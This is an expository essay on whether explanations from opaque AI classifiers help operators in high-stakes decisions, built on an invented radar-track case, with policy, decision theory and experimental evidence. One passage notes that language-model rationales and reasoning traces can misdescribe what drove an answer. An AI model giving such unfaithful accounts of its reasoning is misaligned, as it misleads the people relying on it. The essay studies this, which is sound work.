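# Opaque AI in high-stakes decisions: do explanations reduce uncertainty or only appear to?

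## Opaque classifiers, explanations and the errors at issue

An AI system is opaque, or a black box, when its user can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Many systems that advise people on serious decisions are opaque, including systems that read medical scans, flag benefit claims for investigation or pick out possible targets from sensor data. The operator, the person who receives the output and decides whether to act on it, often has little time and no way to examine how the system works.

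Critics argue that this opacity adds uncertainty to decisions that already involve a lot of it. The usual remedy is an explanation, which is text or a display that accompanies the system's output and gives a reason for it. Whether explanations work depends on whether one measures how sure people feel or how often they are wrong, because either can change without the other. For example, a doctor who reads an explanation may feel surer but make just as many mistakes as before.

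### One radar track, from sensor to operator

In an invented case, an air-defence battery on a coast, near a corridor that airliners use, picks up a radar echo from an object 50 kilometres away. A single echo gives little more than a direction and a distance, so tracking software joins successive echoes into a track, a moving dot with an estimated speed, height and heading. The object is flying at 400 knots at 22,000 feet, descending slowly and heading straight for the battery from a point 6 kilometres outside the corridor. The battery sends a radio query, to which an airliner's transponder would normally reply with an identity code, but gets no reply. At its present speed, the object will arrive in about four minutes.

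The software now passes five numbers to a threat classifier, a model that labels a detected object as hostile or not. The numbers are the speed, the present height, the heading relative to the battery, the distance from the corridor, and a 1 or a 0 for the transponder reply. Engineers built this classifier by feeding a neural network thousands of old tracks that analysts had already labelled, while a training procedure adjusted the network's internal numbers, its weights, until its labels mostly matched the analysts' labels. For a new track the network multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the products, puts each sum through a simple curve, and repeats this layer after layer until a single number *z* is left. A last step squeezes *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

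$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

For this track *z* is 1.9 and the score is 0.87. The developers set the alarm threshold at 0.80, so the label reads "hostile".

The dot on the operator's screen turns red, and the label, score, speed, height and time to arrival appear beside it. The label and score together are the system's recommendation. The screen does not show which of the five inputs moved the score, whether the old tracks included any airliners with broken transponders, why the developers chose 0.80, or how often "hostile" has been right on this stretch of coast. The operator also has information that the classifier lacks. They can watch the object losing height, while the classifier receives only its current height, and they may have heard about a storm pushing airliners off their usual route.

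In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of this kind of opacity. The simplest is secrecy. The manufacturer may treat the weights and training data as trade secrets, or the military may classify them so that an enemy cannot work out how to fly in a way that scores low. The second is lack of training, as when an engineer could understand the technical documents but the operator cannot. The third is complexity, which remains even when everything is open and the reader is an expert. An expert could print out every weight in the network and still be unable to say in a sentence why this track scored 0.87, and a classifier that works on camera images takes in far more than five numbers. Disclosure can remove the first cause and teaching the second, but neither does much about complexity, which most explanation methods target.

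### Case uncertainty, reliability uncertainty and calibration

The operator is uncertain about both the aircraft and the classifier. Case uncertainty is doubt about the matter being decided, here whether the aircraft is hostile. Suppose 200 earlier tracks headed for the battery without a transponder reply, and 60 proved hostile. An operator who knew only this should put the chance that a similar track is hostile at 30%. Case uncertainty is greatest at 50% and disappears at 0 and 100%. The classifier's score is supposed to reduce it by moving the operator's estimate towards either extreme.

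Reliability uncertainty is doubt about how far to trust the system on this particular case. Suppose the testers ran the classifier on 1,000 tracks and it labelled 950 (95%) correctly. Nearly all of those tracks crossed open sea. Only 20 were close to a civil corridor, and the classifier labelled 14 of those (70%) correctly. With such a small sample, the true rate near corridors could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 86% (a 95% confidence interval). The operator needs the corridor figure, which nobody knows well, but has probably heard only the 95%. A high score does not remove this doubt, because the score comes from the system whose reliability is in question.

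Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases that turn out right. If analysts collect 100 tracks that scored about 0.87 and find that 87 were hostile, the scores are well calibrated at that level. If only 60 were hostile, the system is overconfident by 27 percentage points. Full calibration means that the match holds at every level *p* of the score:

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{score} = p) = p$$

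Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. A classifier that gave each of the 200 earlier tracks a score of 0.30 would be perfectly calibrated on them, but its scores could not distinguish the 60 hostile aircraft from the 140 others.

People can also be well or badly calibrated. An operator who feels 90% sure on each of 100 tracks and gets 70 of them right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. An explanation that raises the operator's confidence without changing their accuracy worsens their calibration, even if it feels helpful.

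### The four outcomes of advice

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the operator follows it or rejects it. That gives four outcomes, two of them errors.

| | Operator follows it | Operator rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct decision | Underreliance |
| Recommendation is wrong | Overreliance | Correct decision |

Overreliance, which military studies often call automation bias, is following a wrong recommendation. Underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Researchers often measure it as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from an algorithm even when it does better than people. Each error can lead to more than one kind of disaster. For example, an operator over-relies by trusting a wrong "hostile" label and firing on an airliner with a dead transponder, but also by trusting a wrong "not hostile" label and letting an attacker through.

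Experiments need to count both overreliance and underreliance, because a drop in one can hide a larger rise in the other. Suppose the classifier is right on 90 of 100 tracks. An operator who always follows it makes 10 errors, all of them overreliance. A more sceptical colleague rejects 15 recommendations, of which 6 are wrong and 9 are right. This cuts overreliance errors from 10 to 4 but adds 9 errors of underreliance, for a total of 13, which is 3 more than the operator who always followed the classifier. Rejecting more recommendations reduces total errors only if most of the rejected ones are wrong. The total alone is also not enough to compare the two operators, because shooting down an airliner and missing an attacker have different consequences.

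### The main forms of explanation

Explanations come in several forms, and for the same track they would put quite different things on the screen.

A feature attribution divides the output among the inputs. It might start from 0.25, the classifier's average score over all tracks, then add 0.31 for the missing transponder reply, 0.20 for the heading, 0.10 for the speed and 0.06 for the distance from the corridor, and subtract 0.05 for the height, giving 0.87. Several methods compute these shares, and they can give different results. For an image classifier, the same idea produces a saliency map, which highlights in colour the areas that counted most.

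An explanation by similar examples retrieves the old tracks that most resemble the new one, along with what they turned out to be. The operator might see two strike aircraft and one airliner with a broken transponder. A counterfactual is a change in the input that would have changed the label. For example, with a transponder reply, the score would have been 0.41 and the label "not hostile". Attributions, examples and counterfactuals are usually post-hoc explanations, meaning a separate method or a later step produces them after the model is finished.

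A written rationale gives the reasons in sentences, now usually composed by a language model. For this track it might read: "The aircraft is not answering, has left the civil corridor and is descending towards the battery." An officer could have written that, and each statement is true. But the classifier has no input for descent, so descent cannot have contributed to the 0.87. The rationale is therefore not fully faithful, meaning that it does not accurately describe what the model used. An operator cannot tell this from the sentence alone.

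A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes while working towards its answer, so it exists only where a language model does the judging. For this track, the model might write that no reply came, that the transponder could be faulty, that the track is away from the corridor, and that the available weather data show no storm that would explain this, before concluding "hostile". The answer may not have depended on these steps, even though the trace comes first and so looks like a record of how the model reached it.

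The remaining option is to replace the black box with an interpretable model, one simple enough that people can read its actual calculation. An example is a points score that gives a track 3 points for no transponder reply, 2 for a heading within 10 degrees of the battery, 1 for flying outside the corridor and 1 for a speed above 350 knots, and counts it as hostile at 5 points or more. This track gets 7. The operator can redo the sum in seconds and see that a transponder reply would have reduced it to 4. The explanation is faithful because it is the model itself, although the points may still be badly chosen.

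### Who asks for explanations, and why

Explainability is already official policy in several places, though the texts differ on who should be able to explain what to whom. For American weapons, the central text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to choose technology and data that are open to inspection and audit and "explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that fits the possible consequences of an unintended attack. On a plain reading, the people who must be able to explain the system could be engineers or testers as easily as the operator. To help operators make informed decisions about engaging targets, a separate list requires an interface that is readily understandable to trained operators, gives feedback on the system's status, and provides clear procedures for turning functions on and off,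 but it does not require the interface to give a reason for each label.

The directive's 2023 wording may not last. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, to keep pace with AI. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the defence secretary what safeguards would accompany any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited operators' judgment over the use of force. The 90 days ended in early September, so the 2023 wording is best read as the policy from before the update.

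The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as a guardian of the law of war, recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It is worried about indiscriminate harm, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot keep the attack within the law. The recommendation concerns the weapon's effects, so extensive testing might partly satisfy it even if the model inside remained opaque.

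The European Union's AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes, so it would not cover the radar battery. It does cover hospitals, employers and public offices when they use systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, providers must make such a system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The motive stated in *Recital 72* is concern about "opacity and complexity". Article 13 does not prescribe any form of explanation. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and known risks, but providers have to include information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable". Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, to disregard or override it, and to "remain aware" of automation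 bias, which the article mentions by name.

Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if they consider that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations cover the system's part in the decision and the decision's main elements. The European consumer federation BEUC campaigned for this right because, as its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) explains, people cannot challenge a decision if they do not know why it went against them. Such an explanation comes after the decision, so it may get an error reversed but cannot help the operator avoid making it.

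Much of this is not yet in force. In July 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, and the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) identified only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) records that the Act's general starting date stayed at 2 August 2026, and Article 86 was not postponed. But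 the right in Article 86 covers only decisions based on a high-risk system, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

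## The argument that an opaque threat classifier adds uncertainty

Critics argue that an alert from an opaque classifier can leave the operator less certain than before, because the operator is now unsure about the classifier as well as the aircraft.

Arthur Holland Michel made an early version of this argument in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The report starts from the common view that an AI system should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. One of its examples is a drone that maps a network of tunnels on its own. Even if the drone is exceptionally reliable, nobody can predict exactly what it will do, because nobody knows what it will come across.

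In a webinar a few months earlier, Carnegie Council's *Machines mystérieuses* (2020), Holland Michel raised a similar worry about systems that only advise, such as software that marks enemy positions for a soldier. In an unfamiliar situation, a person may admit to not knowing, while an AI system may answer as usual. Holland Michel also asked whether an operator should believe a system that reports 95% confidence after it has been wrong at that level once. The operator's trust could swing from too much to too little. How far it should move depends on the system's record. If 95 of the last 100 outputs at that confidence level were right, one more error lowers the rate to 94%, which should change the operator's trust very little. An operator who has seen only a handful of outputs has much better reason to doubt the system.

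In the January 2026 essay *The Algorithmic Fog of War*, Rondeaux calls the result a new fog of war, which is confusion about one's own systems rather than a lack of information about the enemy. Rondeaux imagines a Ukrainian artillery commander with two screens. Delta, the army's situational awareness system, gives one target the highest priority, while the targeting software Kropyva suggests another. Both draw on the same data, neither gives a reason, and the commander has minutes to decide.

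That scene is imagined, although both systems exist, but the difficulty Rondeaux describes is real. Before Russia's offensive near Kharkiv in May 2024, a Ukrainian brigade reported that its Starlink satellite connection had become intermittent. When recommendations stop or look strange in such conditions, commanders may be unable to tell a fault from an enemy attack. But a jammed connection would also disrupt a simple program with fully readable rules, so opacity accounts for only part of this uncertainty.

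Writers on nuclear weapons consider the decisions with the shortest deadlines. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) warns that a neural network could be wrong when its operators have too little time or information to challenge it. Her historical example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when an early warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Petrov judged the alert false because a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, and because he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He relied on his knowledge of the situation and of the system's record, and did not need to see the system's inner workings.

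Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, is more worried about false confidence. AI in sensors and intelligence systems could shape what leaders believe without their knowing that AI was involved, and in a crisis they may have no time to ask. These leaders would feel too little doubt, while the artillery commander in Rondeaux's fog feels a great deal. Both writers describe people who could be badly mistaken about how far to rely on the system.

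Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. The classifier's average accuracy does not show whether the present case is a typical one.
2. The operator cannot see what the score rests on.
3. When the score conflicts with the operator's own judgement, the operator therefore cannot work out which to believe.
4. There is too little time to settle the matter in some other way.

The conclusion that the classifier adds uncertainty to the decision concerns systems that label possible threats, and it may not carry over to other military software. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that critiques of one kind of military AI may not apply to another, because each kind has its own uses and ways of failing.

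Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the premise about averages with a system that recognises targets with 98% accuracy, against 88% for a trained person on the same test. They ask whether an operator under fire can trust the machine's answer in the present case because its average is better. The answer might still be worse. Suppose a test has 1,000 images, and the machine is right on all 950 clear ones but on only 30 of the 50 taken through a muddy lens, which makes 98% overall. A person who gets 43 of the muddy images right would be the better judge of those, despite a much worse average. But an operator who has no sign that the present image is unusual should still rely on the machine's higher average. The premise supports the argument only when something shows that the case is unusual, as the nearby civil corridor did for the radar track.

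### What an alert means when threats are rare

If 20 of 1,000 aircraft tracks are hostile, the classifier detects 95% of the hostile aircraft, which is 19, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49. It labels 950 tracks correctly, the same 95% accuracy as in the earlier test. But only 19 of its 68 alerts are right, so a flagged aircraft has about a 28% chance of being hostile.

Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty from information theory, makes it possible to say whether the operator is now more or less uncertain. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability *p*, the entropy in bits is:

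$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain.

| Stage | Tracks | Hostile | Chance of a threat | Case uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any output | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 0.14 bits |
| After an alert | 68 | 19 | 28% | 0.85 bits |
| After no alert | 932 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

An alert raises case uncertainty sixfold, from 0.14 to 0.85 bits, because the operator goes from near certainty that the aircraft is harmless to serious doubt. But alerts are rare. On the other 932 tracks uncertainty nearly vanishes, and the average over all 1,000 is:

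$$0.068 \times 0.85 + 0.932 \times 0.01 \approx 0.07 \text{ bits}$$

So the classifier halves case uncertainty on average, even though each alert increases it. That increase is appropriate, because an operator who stayed 98% sure that a flagged aircraft was harmless would be far too confident. These figures don't depend on opacity, since a fully transparent classifier that made the same errors would produce the same ones.

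Opacity matters more when the operator does not know the error rates. Suppose the classifier still detects 95% of hostile aircraft, but its false-alarm rate near the corridor could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. At 1%, there would be about 10 false alarms among the 980 harmless tracks, and an alert would mean a 66% chance of a threat. At 10%, there would be 98 false alarms, and the chance would be 16%. Because of this reliability uncertainty, the operator does not know whether an aircraft that triggers an alert is more likely to be hostile or harmless.

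An operator can still act on a single figure. If they think rates of 1% and 10% are equally likely, they can average them to 5.5%, which gives a 26% chance of a threat after an alert. That is the right figure to act on for now, though it could change a lot once they learn more about the classifier.

### Free information and the ideal reasoner

A 1967 proof by the British statistician I. J. Good gives a general reason to doubt that more information can make a decision worse. Good showed that free information never lowers the expected result of a decision made by an ideal reasoner, someone who updates probabilities correctly and then chooses the action with the best expected result.

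Let *x* be the classifier's output, *a* an action such as firing or holding fire, and *u(a)* the value of what follows from it. Someone who waits for the output can choose the best action for each value of *x*. Someone who decides beforehand has to choose one action for all of them. Hence:

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid x] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_x P(x)\,E[u(a)\mid x]$$

The left side is the expected value of deciding after seeing the output, and the right side is the expected value of deciding without it. The left side cannot be smaller, because a person who has seen the output can still do whatever they would have done without it.

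The proof assumes that the reasoner's probabilities are sound, including those about the classifier. To see how much depends on this, suppose the operator can only fire or hold fire, and that firing on a harmless aircraft is exactly as bad as letting a hostile one through. This is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple. The operator should then fire only if the chance of a threat is above 50%. The table shows the number of errors over 1,000 tracks.

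| True false-alarm rate | Chance of a threat after an alert | Errors if the operator fires on every alert | Errors if the operator never fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66% | 11 | 20 |
| 5% | 28% | 50 | 20 |
| 10% | 16% | 99 | 20 |

An operator who knows that the false-alarm rate is 1% fires on alerts and cuts the errors from 20 to 11. If the operator knows the rate is 5%, they hold fire and make the same 20 errors as without the classifier. An operator who thinks 1% and 10% are equally likely puts the chance that an alert is a real threat at 26% and also holds fire. This operator does no worse than with no classifier, but misses a possible benefit. Learning the true rate first would cut their expected errors from 20 to about 15.

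An operator does the most damage when confident and wrong. Someone who believes that the rate is 1% when it is 5% will fire on every alert and make 50 errors, 30 more than with no classifier. The false confidence that Shanahan worries about is therefore more dangerous than doubt about the classifier, which only wastes some of the information if the operator handles it well.

Even given Good's result, the premise about averages is still a reason why the classifier may be less useful than its test score suggests. But it does not show that an operator who allows for this difference would be better off without the classifier.

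The second premise, that the operator cannot see what the score rests on, holds in a stronger form. Suppose the operator notices that the aircraft has not answered the radio query, and knows that hostile aircraft fail to answer ten times as often as harmless ones. After an alert, the odds of a threat were 19 to 49. If the classifier does not use the transponder at all, and its errors are unrelated to transponder replies, the silence is new evidence and multiplies the odds by ten, to 190 to 49, or a chance of about 79%. But if the classifier flags only aircraft that do not answer, all 68 alerts came from silent aircraft, so the silence adds nothing and the chance is still 28%. An operator who cannot tell which is true may count the same evidence twice and fire.

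The premise about conflicting judgements is also only partly right. An operator who disagrees with the classifier can in principle weigh their own evidence against its error rates, but they need to know how far that evidence overlaps with the classifier's. A faithful explanation might reveal this, but so might a simple list of the classifier's inputs or a record of how often past alerts on silent aircraft were right.

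Good's result does not apply when time is short, because it assumes that information takes no time or effort to use, and an alert takes attention. If the operator spends four minutes on each alert, the 49 false alarms take more than three hours. Explanations take attention too. However, as Messmer points out, AI in early warning systems could give leaders more time by recognising patterns faster than people can. Whether time runs short depends on the whole process, and an opaque system that warns ten minutes earlier than a transparent one could leave more time for checking.

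### Familiarity and tested accuracy as alternatives

Some philosophers accept that operators need to know when to rely on a system but doubt that operators need explanations. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that operators in the field most need to be able to predict the system's behavior, and that they learn to do this by training with it. Explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or look for the cause of a fault.

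Wood answers Holland Michel's tunnel example by separating two kinds of prediction. Nobody can say exactly what the drone will do, but the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, or even a simple program with fixed rules, because nobody knows what is down there. A commander needs to know what the drone will do *if* it meets a locked door or a person. Operators can learn much of this through practice, without learning why the drone behaves that way.

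Wood's main comparison is with a military assault dog. Nobody can read the dog's mind, yet a good handler can usually predict what it will do and recognise situations in which it may misbehave. An animal psychologist might explain better why dogs act as they do and still be worse at predicting this one. Wood can also distinguish at least six ways in which his own dog, Buddy, sniffs, including one for when Buddy is looking for food he knows is nearby and one for when there is something disgusting to roll in. He could tell a stranger that Buddy sniffs faster when there is food, but the stranger would have no baseline for comparison.

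For the same reason, Wood thinks explanations could do harm. Commanders might assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system, or that someone trained on one system can move to another without much practice. Explainability could become a formality to complete before deployment. Wood also argues that opacity matters little in some uses, such as close combat between fighter jets, where he thinks an AI pilot is unlikely to pick the wrong target. He attributes the USS Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988 to failed teamwork rather than opacity.

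The comparison with dogs has limits, though. A handler works with one dog for years and soon learns whether each prediction was right. An air-defence operator may never learn what most aircraft were, and sees few hostile ones. In the figures above, 49 false alarms among 980 harmless tracks put the false-alarm rate between roughly 4% and 7%, but 19 detections out of 20 are compatible with a true detection rate from about 75% to almost 100%. Practice on ordinary traffic would therefore teach the operator much more about false alarms than about missed attackers. Simulated attacks can help if they resemble real ones.

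Buddy also gives Wood more information than a bare score would. The sniffing shows a handler what the dog is attending to, and such outward signs of an inner state are close to what an explanation is meant to provide. A developer can also replace a classifier overnight with a retrained version under the same name, and some of what the operator has learned about it may then be out of date.

The other reply comes from medicine. *All Boxes Are Black* (2020) quotes a dilemma posed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. A cancer patient can choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but cannot explain how it works, and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Hinton asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal.

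In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that tested accuracy can be enough without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. Many treatments backed by convincing theories have also turned out not to work. London concluded that careful testing for a particular use is a better guide than a plausible theory of why something should work, and that a rule favouring explainable systems could harm patients if it led hospitals to use less accurate ones.

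This is a good answer to the claim that a decision must be unsafe if nobody can explain it, but a weaker answer to the premise about averages. A 90% cure rate is the right figure for a patient who resembles those in the trial, but a patient with a rare condition may reasonably ask how many people like them took part. Radiologists have voiced a similar doubt about opaque tools. More testing can often answer the question, because a hospital can follow its patients and publish separate results for each group. But an air-defence unit may have only a few real attacks to learn from, and most states have none.

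### Changed conditions and enemy deception

Both replies assume that the future will resemble the past. One kind of change is easy to handle. Suppose war breaks out and 200 of every 1,000 aircraft are now hostile, while the classifier's error rates stay the same. It will correctly flag 190 of the hostile aircraft and wrongly flag 40 of the 800 others. An alert now means an 83% chance of a threat instead of 28%. An operator who knows the error rates can make this correction without looking inside the classifier.

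A change in the classifier's error rates is harder to handle. Suppose a storm pushes airliners out of their corridor, which the classifier treats as suspicious, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%. If 20 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile, there are now 196 false alarms, and an alert means only a 9% chance of a threat. The old test figures would mislead an operator who followed London's advice carelessly, although London could fairly reply that nobody had validated the classifier for storms. Wood's well-trained operator would do better if the training included storms. Otherwise, that operator would have to know that distance from the corridor affects the score, which is knowledge about how the classifier works.

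Some changes are hard to prepare for. Holland Michel, in a later report that UNIDIR announced, describes failures of autonomous systems as "known unknowns", meaning that some are certain to happen but people can't say which. Messmer notes that very little data exists from real nuclear crises, so developers would have to train a system on other kinds of crisis, and it could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. A commander could learn little about this risk from a long record of accuracy in peacetime.

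Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) write in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that explainability in object detection often degrades when the data change. Explanations may therefore be least dependable in the same situations as tested accuracy, so operators can't count on them to compensate.

Deception is worse, because the enemy chooses the inputs. In the radar example, a reply from the transponder would have changed the label to "not hostile". An attacker who discovers this can broadcast an airliner's code. If enough attackers do this to reduce the detection rate from 95% to 50%, the classifier will miss 10 of the 20 hostile aircraft instead of 1. The operator's screen will look no different, but the chance that an aircraft with no alert is a threat will have risen from 0.1% to 1.1%.

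London's reply depends on stable accuracy, which medicine can often come close to because tumours do not change their behaviour to avoid detection by a scanner. An intelligent enemy can, so the detection rate from last year's tests applies only to attackers who behave like those in the tests. Good's guarantee is also weaker here, because it compares deciding with and without the output while everything else stays the same, and an enemy who knows that the battery relies on a classifier may attack differently.

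Wood emphasizes predictability, but a system that its operator can predict may also be predictable to the enemy. Rondeaux points out that an adversary can learn what triggers a response by watching and testing, without finding out why it works, while the operator needs to know why the system gives weight to certain patterns and whether the data behind them are sound. In the short story by Andrew Liptak that her essay discusses, a child pulls a wagon full of old phones down a street, the army's navigation system registers the phones as a crowd, and the convoy takes another road into an ambush.

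Extra sensors may help, but Jatho and Kroll doubt that they are a complete answer. Fooling radar and cameras together is harder than fooling one of them, but each added input is also one more thing an attacker can manipulate. People can be deceived too, and camouflage is far older than AI. An operator can check a false transponder code against something the attacker does not control, such as the airline's flight plan or a patrolling jet's view of the aircraft, but to think of doing so, they need some reason to suspect that the classifier is relying on the code.

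## When an explanation can prevent a wrong decision

An explanation might give the operator that reason. Whether it leads to fewer mistakes depends on which recommendations the operator then rejects.

### Following right and wrong recommendations

Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *r* the share of the right ones that the operator follows, and *w* the share of the wrong ones that the operator follows. The operator can reach a correct decision by following a right recommendation, which happens in *a·r* of all cases, or by rejecting a wrong one, which happens in (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*). With only two options, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. So:

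$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use the same sum to separate how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. If an explanation changes *r* by Δ*r* and *w* by Δ*w*, accuracy changes by:

$$a\,\Delta r - (1-a)\,\Delta w$$

Suppose that in wartime the classifier labels 100 aircraft hostile, and 80 of them are. Without an explanation, the operator follows 90% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones. The operator therefore follows 72 right labels and rejects 8 wrong ones, making 80 correct decisions.

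The developers then add an explanation that is merely persuasive, such as a fluent rationale that makes every label sound well founded. The operator now follows 98% of the right labels and 90% of the wrong ones, and makes an average of 78.4 + 2 = 80.4 correct decisions. A different explanation helps the operator tell right labels from wrong ones. The operator still follows 90% of the right labels but only 30% of the wrong ones, and makes an average of 72 + 14 = 86 correct decisions.

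The persuasive explanation slightly improves accuracy, but it also leads the operator to fire on 18 harmless aircraft instead of 12. The gain in accuracy depends on the classifier being right most of the time. If a storm reduces the share of correct labels to 60%, the operator makes 70 correct decisions without the explanation and 62.8 with it.

Accuracy can rise even when people cannot tell which advice is right. In that case *r* and *w* are equal, but as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, following more advice still helps if the AI is right more than half the time. If 80% of labels are right, an operator who switches from following a random half of them to following them all raises their accuracy from 50% to 80%.

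Something like this probably happened in a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine with help from an AI that was consistently better at the task than they were. Some participants saw randomly chosen words highlighted. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalyzed the experiment in *Explanations are a Means to an End* and found that these random highlights raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for real ones. Random highlights give no clue about whether the AI is right, so the gain most likely came from people following the AI more often.

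### When one error costs ten times the other

All 100 labels in the example are "hostile", so following a wrong one means firing on a harmless aircraft, and rejecting a correct one means letting an attacker through. The table shows the total harm when one of these errors counts as 10 and the other as 1.

| | Correct decisions | Cost if firing on a harmless aircraft is ten times worse | Cost if missing an attacker is ten times worse |
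|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80 | 128 | 92 |
| Persuasive explanation | 80.4 | 181.6 | 34 |
| Explanation that helps tell right from wrong | 86 | 68 | 86 |
| Always fire | 80 | 200 | 20 |
| Never fire | 20 | 80 | 800 |

The persuasive explanation makes the operator fire more often, which does a lot of harm if firing on a harmless aircraft is the worse error. If missing an attacker is worse, the persuasive explanation leads to better results than the one that improves the operator's judgement. But always firing leads to even better results in that case, and a commander could order it without any explanation from the AI.

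For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people's results with a baseline, the better of always following the AI and always following one's own judgement. It also splits people's losses into those from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and those from following it on the wrong cases. In the example, the operator without an explanation follows 84 labels. The operator would make 96 correct decisions if those included all 80 right labels, but only 64 if they included all 20 wrong ones.

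The researchers applied this split to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI slightly too often, but most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Correcting the rate alone would have gained them little, so an explanation that only raised or lowered their general trust in the AI would not have helped much.

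### What an explanation is worth to an ideal reasoner

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that researchers can't call a decision biased until they know what the best decision would have been, given what the person had been told. To work that out, they need to specify the possible states of the world, the possible actions, the payoff for each combination, and the probabilities linking what the person sees to the true state. Of 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best choice. In the others, some people who seemed to rely too much on the AI may have been making a sensible guess about an unclear task.

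Guo, Ustun and Hullman apply the same approach to explanations. The value of a piece of information is the best expected payoff with it minus the best expected payoff without it, which is the difference between the two sides of Good's inequality. If both errors are equally bad, an operator who has only the 100 alerts does best by firing every time, which is right 80 times. Suppose the operator can also look up flight plans, and 15 of the 20 harmless aircraft match one, as do 4 of the 80 attackers. An operator who holds fire only on matches makes 76 + 15 = 91 correct decisions, so the flight plans are worth 11 correct decisions per 100.

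A feature attribution is different, because a program calculates it from the track and the classifier's output. An ideal reasoner already has both, and knows how often each combination of the two has meant an attack. So the attribution leaves the probability where it was:

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{track, output, explanation}) = P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{track, output})$$

An explanation that doesn't change the probability doesn't change the best decision either, so it is worth nothing. The same is true of any explanation that comes only from the input and the model. Expecting such an explanation to help means assuming that people don't use all the information they already have.

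A real operator may not see all the inputs and rarely knows how often each kind of alert has been right. In the earlier example, the chance of a threat was either 28% or 79%, depending on whether the classifier had already counted the missing transponder reply. An ideal reasoner would know whether it had, and a real operator could learn this from an explanation.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe several kinds of limited reasoner. One misreads the input, perhaps by overlooking the aircraft's heading, and an explanation may draw their attention to what they missed. Another has the right probabilities but chooses badly, for example under time pressure. An explanation that contradicts what this person knows can warn them that the label is probably wrong. A third knows nothing about the subject or the system's record. Highlights can't help this person, who has nothing to compare them with, but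 being told how likely the label is to be right could.

People can leave much of the information in an AI's predictions unused. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people tried to spot deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total value of the available information, but the decisions of people who had seen those predictions contained only about 30%.

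The researchers also designed an explanation to recover some of this lost value. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Two useful facts about each house were given meaningless names so that one of the AIs could use them but people could not. Some participants saw ordinary SHAP values, a common form of feature attribution. Others saw the same values with highlights on the inputs that gave the AI the most information people had been missing.

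With the AI that used the disguised facts, errors fell by 6.9 percentage points with the highlights, 5.9 with SHAP alone and 6.0 with no explanation. With an equally accurate AI that lacked those facts, errors fell by only 5.3 points with the highlights. This supports the theory, but the gain was only about one point, and the researchers had designed the task to give the AI information that people did not have.

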